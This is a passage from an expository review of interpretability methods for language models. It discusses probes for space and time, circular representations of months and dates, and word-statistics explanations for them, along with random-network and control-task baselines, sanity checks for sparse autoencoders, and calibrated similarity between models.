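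Close neighbours deserve more trust, but a flat map can't always preserve them. For example, a dictionary might have a latent for "mammal" with direction $m$ and fifty latents for particular mammals. Each animal's direction lies halfway between $m$ and a second direction unique to that animal, and these second directions are perpendicular to $m$ and to each other. Each animal latent is then 0.77 from "mammal" and 1 from every other animal, so "mammal" is the nearest neighbour of all fifty. On a flat map it can be the nearest neighbour of at most five, so at least 45 of the animals will appear closer to another latent, and a reader could easily miss that the dictionary has a general latent at the centre of the group.

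This would be easy to check for. Anyone who publishes a plot of latents can report the recall and list the nearest neighbours, by dot product in the full space, of the latents they discuss. They can also redraw the plot with different settings and random starting positions. The tool that accompanies *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* is meant to show where a particular plot stretches or compresses the data. Colouring the islands by cluster provides weaker support than it appears to. Chari and Pachter point out that common software for cell data passes the same graph of neighbours to both the clustering and plotting algorithms, so the colours and islands will tend to agree even if the graph describes the data poorly.

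The accuracy test that favoured t-SNE and UMAP is harder to apply to latents, which don't come with types. A researcher could sort the latents' automatic descriptions into topics such as law or medicine and count how often neighbours on the plot share a topic. High accuracy would show that the plot groups latents with similar descriptions. The researcher would still need a substitution test to check whether those latents function similarly in the model.

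## Shapes fitted to model activations

Plotting methods such as t-SNE arrange activations without using a shape chosen in advance. Researchers can also start from an arrangement they expect, such as a map of the world or a ring of months, and measure how well recorded activations fit it. They do this without intervening in the model.

### Probes for place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of open language models from Meta. They ran 39,585 place names through each model and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the activation's numbers. They also fitted probes to predict the coordinates of places in the United States and New York City, and the dates of historical figures, works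 of entertainment and news headlines. They scored the probes by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

On names held out from training, linear probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States, 0.36 for New York City and 0.84 for the death years of historical figures. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as strong evidence that the information is linear.

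They also recognized that a probe could produce a map that the model doesn't have. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country and nothing else about location. A probe could give each country's direction a weight equal to that country's latitude, which would place every city near the middle of its country even though all the geography was in the probe's weights.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probes with one country left out at a time, then predicted the locations of places in that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predictions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Random guesses would score 0.5. In the largest model, leaving the country out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They called this weak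 evidence for a map, because directions for larger regions could have the same effect.

Later work has measured how much of such scores a much simpler method could achieve. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted coordinates from the spelling of the names alone, using counts of sequences of two to four characters. This reached an $R^2$ of 0.61 for the world, perhaps because endings such as "-ville" are regional. Garg treats that score as a floor and asks how much of the gap between it and a perfect score the probe closes:

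$$\frac{0.91 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} \approx 0.77.$$

The world map therefore contains much more than spelling. For New York City, the floor is 0.33, about the same as the largest model's 0.36 and above the smallest model's 0.22. Names in the city often include a borough or a number, so these scores are not evidence that the models have a map of it.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) replaced the activations with word vectors from programs such as GloVe, averaged over the words in each name. These fixed vectors record which words occur together, yet they scored 0.50 to 0.59 when used to predict coordinates. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, scored 0.79. That matched a small Pythia model but fell short of the smallest Llama-2, which scored about 0.9 on the same places. Half of Llama-2's predictions were within 760 km of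 the right place, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors.

Much of the accuracy comes from information about which country a place is in. Guessing the average location of each place's true country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96. Within countries, the latitudes predicted from Llama-2's activations had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent, predictions from every kind of vector, including Llama-2's activations, were worse than guessing the continent's average. However, Llama-2's activations do contain some information about location within countries. After Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that country membership predicts linearly, a new probe still ordered places within countries, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude.

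The same substitution works for emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues reported directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories that never name the emotion. On similar stories, Barenholtz's averaged word vectors picked the right emotion from twelve options 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for uniform guessing.

### Distances along a curve

A probe needs a target value for every input, but researchers usually find a circle of months by projection, which needs none. They record activations for the names of the months, sometimes keep only the part that a group of SAE latents reconstructs, and apply PCA. When they plot the first two components, the months may form a ring in calendar order. Engels and colleagues found such rings for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, a small open model. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large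 Language Models*, also plotted the third component and found that the rings weave up and down along it, which a plot of the first two components can't show.

They propose a theory of how such curves relate to concepts. A graded concept has a set of possible values and a distance between any two of them. For example, when the values are dates in the year, 31 December is one day from 1 January. They first assume that values and directions in activation space correspond one to one and continuously. Under this assumption, a cycle becomes a loop and a timeline becomes an open curve, but either may bend in any way.

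Their second assumption concerns cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. For two nearby values a distance $d$ apart, they assume that the cosine similarity is $g(d^2)$, where $g$ is some smooth function that decreases from 1. For small $d$, the squared distance between the two scaled vectors is then

$$2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2,$$

so a small step between values becomes a step along the curve that is $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long. Adding up small steps gives their theorem: distances along the curve are proportional to distances between the values. Straight-line distances need not be, because the curve may bend back towards itself.

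Modell and colleagues tested the theory on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, and on colours and dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI. To estimate distances along the curve, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and found the shortest route through the links. The years came out almost perfectly in order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart. They then replaced each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. Distances on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. The scale makes the step from 1998 to 1999 almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

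Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after an even one had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance. A model released in another year would provide an independent test, because the offset of 2019 should change with the release year. The dates fitted an evenly spaced cycle well, with a correlation of 0.97, but they call the result for colours only weakly plausible. To get these fits, they had to keep only the first few components of the text embeddings, although the others often had clear structure too.

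### Comparing rival shapes

Supervised multidimensional scaling lets researchers compare several shapes on the same activations. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and applied it mainly to expressions of time. The researcher calculates the distances that a hypothesised shape would produce, instead of measuring dissimilarities.

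Each activation gets a label $y$, which for dates runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. If $\delta$ is the difference between two labels, the target distance for a line is $\delta$. For a circle it is

$$d = 2\sin\big(\pi \min(\delta, 1 - \delta)\big),$$

the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius one. Take mid-January at 0.05, late July at 0.55 and mid-December at 0.95. On the line, January is 0.5 from July and 0.9 from December. On the circle, it is 2 from July and only 0.62 from December.

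Multidimensional scaling turns the target distances into target points. The researcher then fits a linear projection $W$ that sends each activation as close as possible to its target point, which is the same calculation as fitting a linear probe. The score is the stress on activations that the fit did not use:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \big(\lVert Wx_i - Wx_j \rVert - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}.$$

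The held-out test is essential here, because they fitted each projection to at most 500 activations with thousands of numbers each.

In one task the prompt describes three people who each took a bus on a different date, and ends with "The first person that took a bus was". Tiblias and colleagues recorded the activation at the end of the prompt and labelled it with the right person's date. Other tasks used durations, times of day and events of the twentieth century. These are the scores for Llama-3.2-3B on five of the seven shapes they tried, given as $-\log S$, so higher is better:

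| Task | Line | Logarithmic line | Semicircle | Circle | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1.85 | 1.23 | 2.15 | **2.27** | 0.46 |
| Durations | 1.87 | **2.94** | 2.10 | 1.87 | 1.16 |
| Twentieth-century events | 1.81 | 1.74 | **1.99** | 1.71 | 0.58 |
| Times of day | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.96 | **1.21** | 0.89 |
| Seasons | 6.31 | 6.23 | 6.55 | 6.52 | **6.85** |

The best-fitting shapes were mostly the same across models from three families, and they also matched across Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In a separate test on cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map in all three models tested. Shuffling the labels made the fits worse, by a large margin in most tasks.

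But many of the differences are small. For dates, the circle led the semicircle by 0.12 and a seventh shape, a circle with discrete steps, by only 0.06. Tiblias and colleagues repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the data and found that the winners led consistently, but the runner-up can still be a good description. They suggest that a model may have several valid shapes for one concept. They also warn that the logarithmic line for durations may be due to the labels, which were roughly logarithmically spaced.

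The seasons task used the same sentences about dates but asked, for example, who was "born in spring". Tiblias and colleagues think the shape changed from a circle to clusters because the model reshaped its representation to suit the question. But the labels also changed, from 365 dates to four seasons. The question also names the season just before the last token, so the very high scores may only mean that the activation still encodes that word.

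The models often failed at the tasks even when their shapes scored well. Only the instruction-tuned Llama models did better than chance. Qwen2.5-3B did not, yet its circle of dates scored 2.86, well above Llama-3.2-3B's 2.27. Tiblias and colleagues used only activations from correctly answered prompts, but a model guessing among three names would still be right a third of the time. Among the models that beat chance, shape scores and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.51.

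They also added noise to the few dimensions that the projection had picked out. This lowered accuracy, while the same noise in a random set of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. So the model needs information in those dimensions. But this test can't show whether the model computes along a circle or looks up each date separately, because noise would destroy the date in either case.

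### A circle from word counts

If models that can't do a task have the same shapes as models that can, the shapes may have a source outside the task. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to how often words occur near each other. They begin with a table that compares how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together, $P_{ij}$, with how often they would if they were independent:

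$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

Programs such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate this table. Karkada and colleagues assume that, for words on a common scale, $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between the two words. The entry for March and May would then equal the entry for October and December. They call this translation symmetry and find that the months in English Wikipedia follow it closely.

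The circle follows from a short calculation. Number the months from 0 to 11 and let $c(m)$ be the entry for two months that are $m$ apart, counting around the year, so that $c(m) = c(-m)$. An eigenvector of the table is a list of numbers that multiplication by the table only rescales, and the factor is its eigenvalue. To check that the wave $v_k = \cos(2\pi nk/12)$ is an eigenvector, multiply it by row $j$ of the table and write $m$ for $k - j$:

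$$\sum_k c(k-j)\cos\frac{2\pi nk}{12} = \sum_m c(m)\cos\frac{2\pi n(j+m)}{12}$$

$$= \cos\frac{2\pi nj}{12}\sum_m c(m)\cos\frac{2\pi nm}{12} \;-\; \sin\frac{2\pi nj}{12}\sum_m c(m)\sin\frac{2\pi nm}{12}.$$

The last sum is zero, because the terms for $m$ and $-m$ cancel. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

$$\lambda_n = \sum_m c(m)\cos\frac{2\pi nm}{12}.$$

The same steps show that the sine wave is also an eigenvector with the same $\lambda_n$. The learned vectors consist of these eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, so month $j$ gets the coordinates

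$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{12}}\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\tfrac{4\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\tfrac{4\pi j}{12},\ \dots\right).$$

The first two coordinates place the months evenly around a circle. Suppose the table has 0.8 for a month with itself, 0.4 for neighbours, 0.2 for months two apart, 0.1 for months three apart and 0 otherwise. Then $\lambda_1$ is 1.69, $\lambda_2$ is 0.8 and the rest are smaller. The circle has a radius of 0.53, and the next two coordinates trace a circle of radius 0.37 twice a year. A plot of the first two coordinates shows only the first circle. Adding the third coordinate adds a wave that rises and falls twice a year, which explains the weaving that Modell and colleagues saw in three dimensions.

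Years don't wrap around, so the waves no longer have to fit into the range of years a whole number of times. The first component runs from one end of the range to the other, and the second bends the line into an open loop, which agrees with the semicircle that Tiblias and colleagues found for twentieth-century events. Karkada and colleagues confirmed the predicted curves in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and also found a good match in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In the word vectors, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that the symmetry breaks down. Exact symmetry would make equal intervals equally long everywhere on the curve, so GPT-2 can't have it either if its recent years really are further apart.

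The theory also explains why linear probes can read off dates and places. On a scale from −1 to 1, a position $x$ is a sum of waves:

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac12 \sin 2\pi x + \tfrac13 \sin 3\pi x - \dots\right).$$

A probe that adds up just the first five waves reaches an $R^2$ of 0.89. High scores like Gurnee and Tegmark's are therefore expected wherever words for nearby times or places tend to occur together.

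### Removing the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle came only from months occurring near other months. In the Wikipedia table, they set every entry for a pair of months to zero, the value for independent words, and computed new 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more with August, so December and January get similar vectors because they have similar relations to thousands of other words. The vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they can't reproduce every entry in the table, and the strong seasonal pattern across the vocabulary outweighs the 144 edited entries. In a smaller test, the twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle. When Karkada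 and colleagues replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order.

The researchers did not retrain a language model on edited text, and they proved their results only for word vectors. The match with Gemma makes it likely that text statistics shape the curves in language models too, but these statistics don't fully determine them. The word vector for "May" lies off the circle because "may" is also a verb, but in the language model that distortion fades when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

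This makes it harder to dismiss the circles as accidents of plotting, since a theory predicts their shape from measurements of text. But it also makes a circle weaker evidence that the model computes with it. Word vectors have the circle although they compute nothing, and any model that learns which words go together would probably acquire it, whether or not its later layers do arithmetic on dates. Finding the circle in several models is also weak evidence that they share a method, because they all learned from similar text.

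### Decodable and used

Karkada and colleagues think that language models use these shapes, and cite experiments in which researchers intervened on them, including the circle of weekdays. Only such experiments can distinguish information a probe can decode from information the model uses. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early method by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find the direction for a property, removed that direction from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed.

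Directions that can be used to decode a concept from a model's activations may have little effect on its output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), researchers looked for directions that link a word to its broader category. They could decode the category in all four models they tested, with accuracies from about 0.5 to 0.9. But in Qwen3 14B, changing the activations along those directions often had little effect on the words the model predicted.

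*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers used an SAE to split the probe's direction into latents, then ranked the latents by how well they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for latents that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. Gurnee and Tegmark had found neurons for place and time by comparing the neurons' weights with a probe's direction, but they had to intervene on the neurons to show whether they affected the model's answers.

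## Comparisons with random networks and random data

A high probe score or a map showing the months in a ring is hard to interpret unless we know what the same method finds when there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis, standard at the time, found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict emotional situations. A scan covers so many places that some will fit any pattern by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this.

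*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and looked for directions that correlated with whether a review was positive. They found several at the usual 5% significance level, though they expected these to disappear after correcting for the number of tests. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance. That result is less likely to be luck, because a random network's activations still depend on the input words, and words like "awful" indicate sentiment.

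### Seven weekdays and many projections

A search through enough projections can find the weekdays in order around a circle by chance. Seven points have $7! = 5{,}040$ arrangements around a ring, or 360 if we ignore rotations and reflections, so a single projection of activations unrelated to the calendar has a 1 in 360 chance of showing the days in the right order.

A researcher who tries 360 independent projections finds at least one correct order with probability

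$$1 - \left(\frac{359}{360}\right)^{360} \approx 0.63.$$

Trying that many is easy. The first ten principal components form 45 pairs, so a model with 32 layers offers 1,440 planes. If these were independent, the chance of finding a correct order in at least one would be 98%. A correct order of months is much less likely to appear by chance. Months have $11!/2$, or about 20 million, arrangements, so even a million independent projections would have only about a 5% chance of producing a correct one.

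Real projections aren't independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. A researcher can account for this by repeatedly shuffling the day labels, rerunning the entire search and recording whether it succeeds. If it succeeds for 80 of 1,000 shuffles, a correct order found with the real labels is much weaker evidence than it would be if the chance of success were 1 in 360. Each search must include every layer and plane the researcher would have been willing to report.

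### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also succeed because it learns the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags, kept that tag fixed in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. English grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

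Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved its accuracy largely by memorising words.

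Earlier researchers had used untrained networks as baselines, but Hewitt and Liang show that this comparison can hide what a trained network has learned. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. Selectivity differed more, at 31.4 points for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. Word identity was easier to read from the untrained network, so the probe could rely on it more. On ELMo's second layer, more of the probe's accuracy had to come from something the model had learned.

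Control tasks have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they imitate linguistic tasks poorly because the best strategy for them is pure memorisation. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested that it learned less by itself than rival probes did. The paper questions whether all success on random labels comes from the probe, because the activations also contribute if they make words easy to identify.

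Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them to test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well by reading only the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in their main results beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

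### Autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers can test SAEs, which have no labels to shuffle, by randomising the model under study. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. One version had the model's weights from before training. For another, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A third kept the trained word vectors and randomised the other weight matrices in the same way.

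Another control, on which any SAE should fail, used the trained weights but gave each token a fresh random vector every time it appeared. The network's input therefore contained nothing to distinguish "elephant" from any other word.

For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, these auto-interpretability scores overlapped for the trained and random versions, while the control's scores were close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also much closer between trained and random models than between either and the control. The gap in auto-interpretability scores between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' 2023 finding that these scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

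The latents in random networks were simple. One responded to "trainers", another to "Fest" and another to "Stark". Heap and colleagues measured this simplicity by the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is zero if only one token activates the latent. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers respond to more abstract properties. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well, a difference that the average score did not show.

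There is a good reason for an SAE to find sensible latents in a random network. In the small network with directions $e$ for elephant and $p$ for pink, the activation for a pink elephant is $2e + p$. If a random layer multiplies this by a table of weights $W$, the result is

$$W(2e + p) = 2We + Wp.$$

The directions have changed, but the activation is still a sum of two units of elephant and one of pink. An SAE trained on the output could learn the direction $We$, which could then be described correctly. Real layers also contain steps such as ReLU that don't preserve sums. But in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks with such a step kept or strengthened the sparse structure of their inputs. They leave open whether keeping or strengthening that structure matters more in transformers.

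A latent for "trainers" in a random transformer therefore describes something true of the activations, because the word is in the input and the random weights have not erased it. But it can't be evidence that the model learned anything. Heap and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to average scores and don't claim that SAEs miss what trained models have learned. In an earlier study of chess-playing transformers, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork isn't a single token in the input, so a random network can't easily pass it on.

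### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised the SAE. They compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps the random direction it started with, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
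- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs excite each latent, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these on activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They tried several SAE designs, including BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token.

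They measured reconstruction by the share of the activations' variance that the SAE explained. For sparse probing, they picked the latent or latents that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, and trained a probe on those alone. The causal editing test, called RAVEL, transfers some latent values from one word to another. After a successful transfer from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 latents active on average:

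| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

To measure auto-interpretability, a language model described 200 latents from each SAE and then judged 100 passages per latent, half of which activated it. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Some latents in the restricted SAEs still had abstract descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

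Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs and that current tests can't certify that an SAE has found meaningful features. The second claim is better supported than the first. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Among the baselines, the frozen decoder has the best probing score and the soft-frozen decoder has the best editing score. In significance tests covering all models, layers and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The other comparisons don't show that the versions are equal, because each used only three training runs and benchmark scores are noisy.

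Descriptions and probes both depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. A frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, although the encoder has to adapt to random directions. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter baseline for these two tests, and it does clearly worse at this layer. On probing with one latent, where guessing scores 0.5, it scores 0.638, compared with 0.721 for the trained SAE. That is still high for random weights, but Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance, just as searching through many planes can turn up a circle by chance.

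The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest competitor but also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that any of its latents can align exactly with a given feature's direction. But a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a close resemblance.

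Their results suggest that this freedom matters for causal editing. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681. When they fixed the same kind of random starting directions completely, it was 0.562. Probing scores showed no such decline in the same four settings, at 0.659, 0.639, 0.637 and 0.669.

In the other two layers, all versions have similar editing scores, probably because the test barely works there. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would leave every fact alone, including the one it was supposed to change. Fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 in these layers, and one frozen-decoder SAE for Llama scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance. When two methods both score this close to 0.5, we can't use the similarity to judge what either has learned.

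*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, similarly notes that freezing one part of an SAE leaves the other weights and the thresholds free to learn. The experiments therefore limit what a high score can establish about learned directions, but they don't show that the SAE as a whole learned nothing. The review also cites Makelov and colleagues (2025), whose causal test on the indirect object identification task did distinguish trained dictionaries from one with a frozen random decoder.

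### Similarity between networks

Random comparisons have also changed a well-known claim about how similarly different models represent the world. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, even if one network processes text and another processes images. If so, we could learn something about other models from a map of one. The evidence came from comparing vision models' activations on images with language models' activations on the matching captions.

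Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. This is partly because their activations are wider, meaning that each contains more numbers. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares two tables, one for each model, of the dot products between all the items. In a very wide space, random vectors are almost at right angles, so all the items look about equally unrelated. Two wide, unrelated models therefore produce nearly the same table, and with a fixed number of items their CKA approaches 1 as they get wider. Some models in the original comparison had eight times as many numbers per activation as there were items.

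Depth has a similar effect because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each offer 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores tends to be larger than the highest of ten.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items in one model so that each image is matched with the wrong caption, then compute the score again. They repeat this hundreds of times and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed. If $s$ is the original score and 1 is the maximum, the calibrated score is

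$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, and 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1. When the reported score is the maximum over layers, the researcher must apply each shuffle to all layers at once and take the maximum again. Correcting each pair of layers separately doesn't remove the bias from taking the maximum.

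The comparison covered 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For Procrustes distance, another measure that compares the overall arrangement of items, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 in a smaller set of models.

Calibration barely changed the results for neighbours. Mutual nearest neighbours applies the recall score for plots to two models, with ten neighbours per item. The overlap expected by chance is only $10/1023$, or about 1%, regardless of width. The score's correlation with ability was 0.85 before calibration and 0.84 after. More able models agreed more on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

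Gröger and colleagues say that this refines rather than refutes the Platonic hypothesis. All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. The growth in overall similarity as models improved mostly disappeared, although a correlation of 0.45 means that some of it remained. The result better supports transferring a list of neighbours from one model to another than transferring the distances on a plot.

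The shuffling test assumes that the items are interchangeable. If the data contain groups of related items, the researcher has to shuffle in a way that preserves the groups. The test also shows only whether any relationship exists. Two untrained networks given the same text would probably pass, because both would carry information about which words were in it.

### What a tie or a win establishes

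If a trained system and its random counterpart get the same score, that score isn't evidence for anything the counterpart lacks. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), researchers used an SAE to detect changes in a model's activations after fine-tuning. When they replaced the SAE with 32,768 random directions, keeping about 50 active at a time, they still detected the changes. They concluded that the activations do change, but that detecting the changes isn't evidence about the SAE's latents.

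Latents may still be meaningful when the trained and random systems get the same score, as the latent for "trainers" and ELMo's second layer illustrate. The systems may reach that score for different reasons, or the test may be too crude to tell them apart. A researcher then needs a more specific test, such as measuring how a latent's activity is spread over tokens.

When a trained system clearly beats its random counterpart, what the two have in common can't fully explain its score. *SAE-Audit* (2026) predicts properties of clinical trials from a language model's activations, and in its tests SAE latents outscored an equal number of random directions. Both dictionaries read the same activations, so the result is evidence that the trained dictionary matters for this task. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three baselines alongside any new SAE design, using the same data and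 several runs of each. They also recommend reporting the gap separately for every test.

When an SAE outperforms a randomised comparison, the explanation this rules out depends on what the researcher randomised. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting for false findings of this kind "a low bar" and lists other comparisons, such as randomising a single block of the network or using a checkpoint from partway through training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an SAE whose decoder directions are shuffled among its features, like swapping "elephant" and "pink" but on a larger scale. If the original SAE scores better than the shuffled one on a test, the test is at least sensitive to the directions.

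A circle of months would easily beat a fully random network, because nothing in such a network would place January next to December. But the circle also appears in word vectors that Karkada and colleagues computed from text statistics alone. The random network is a sufficient baseline for claiming that a language model learned the order of the months, but a researcher who claims that the model's layers add anything to the statistics of word use has to beat the word vectors, as Barenholtz tried to do for maps of the world.

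## Repeated training runs and rival maps of one network

Researchers can test a method on random networks and data. They can also apply it twice to the same network and compare the two maps. If the maps disagree, neither is determined by the network alone.

### Differences that don't matter

Two maps can look different and still be equivalent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give two examples. Shuffling an SAE's latents doesn't change what it computes, as long as the encoder and decoder are reordered in the same way. In a ReLU network, doubling a latent's activation and halving the length of its decoder column also leaves the output unchanged. Researchers usually fix the columns at length one, which rules out the second change.

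Rotating a plot of latents is harmless too, but people also use a dictionary to find directions in the model. Rotating all the decoder columns together would preserve the distances between latents, but steering along "pink" would no longer push the model toward pink things.

One dictionary might have latents for "pig" and "mammal", while another has latents for "pig" and "mammals other than pigs". Reordering, rescaling or rotating the first dictionary cannot produce the second. At most one of them can match how the model divides animals.

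### The same data with another seed

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of the model's sixth MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately.

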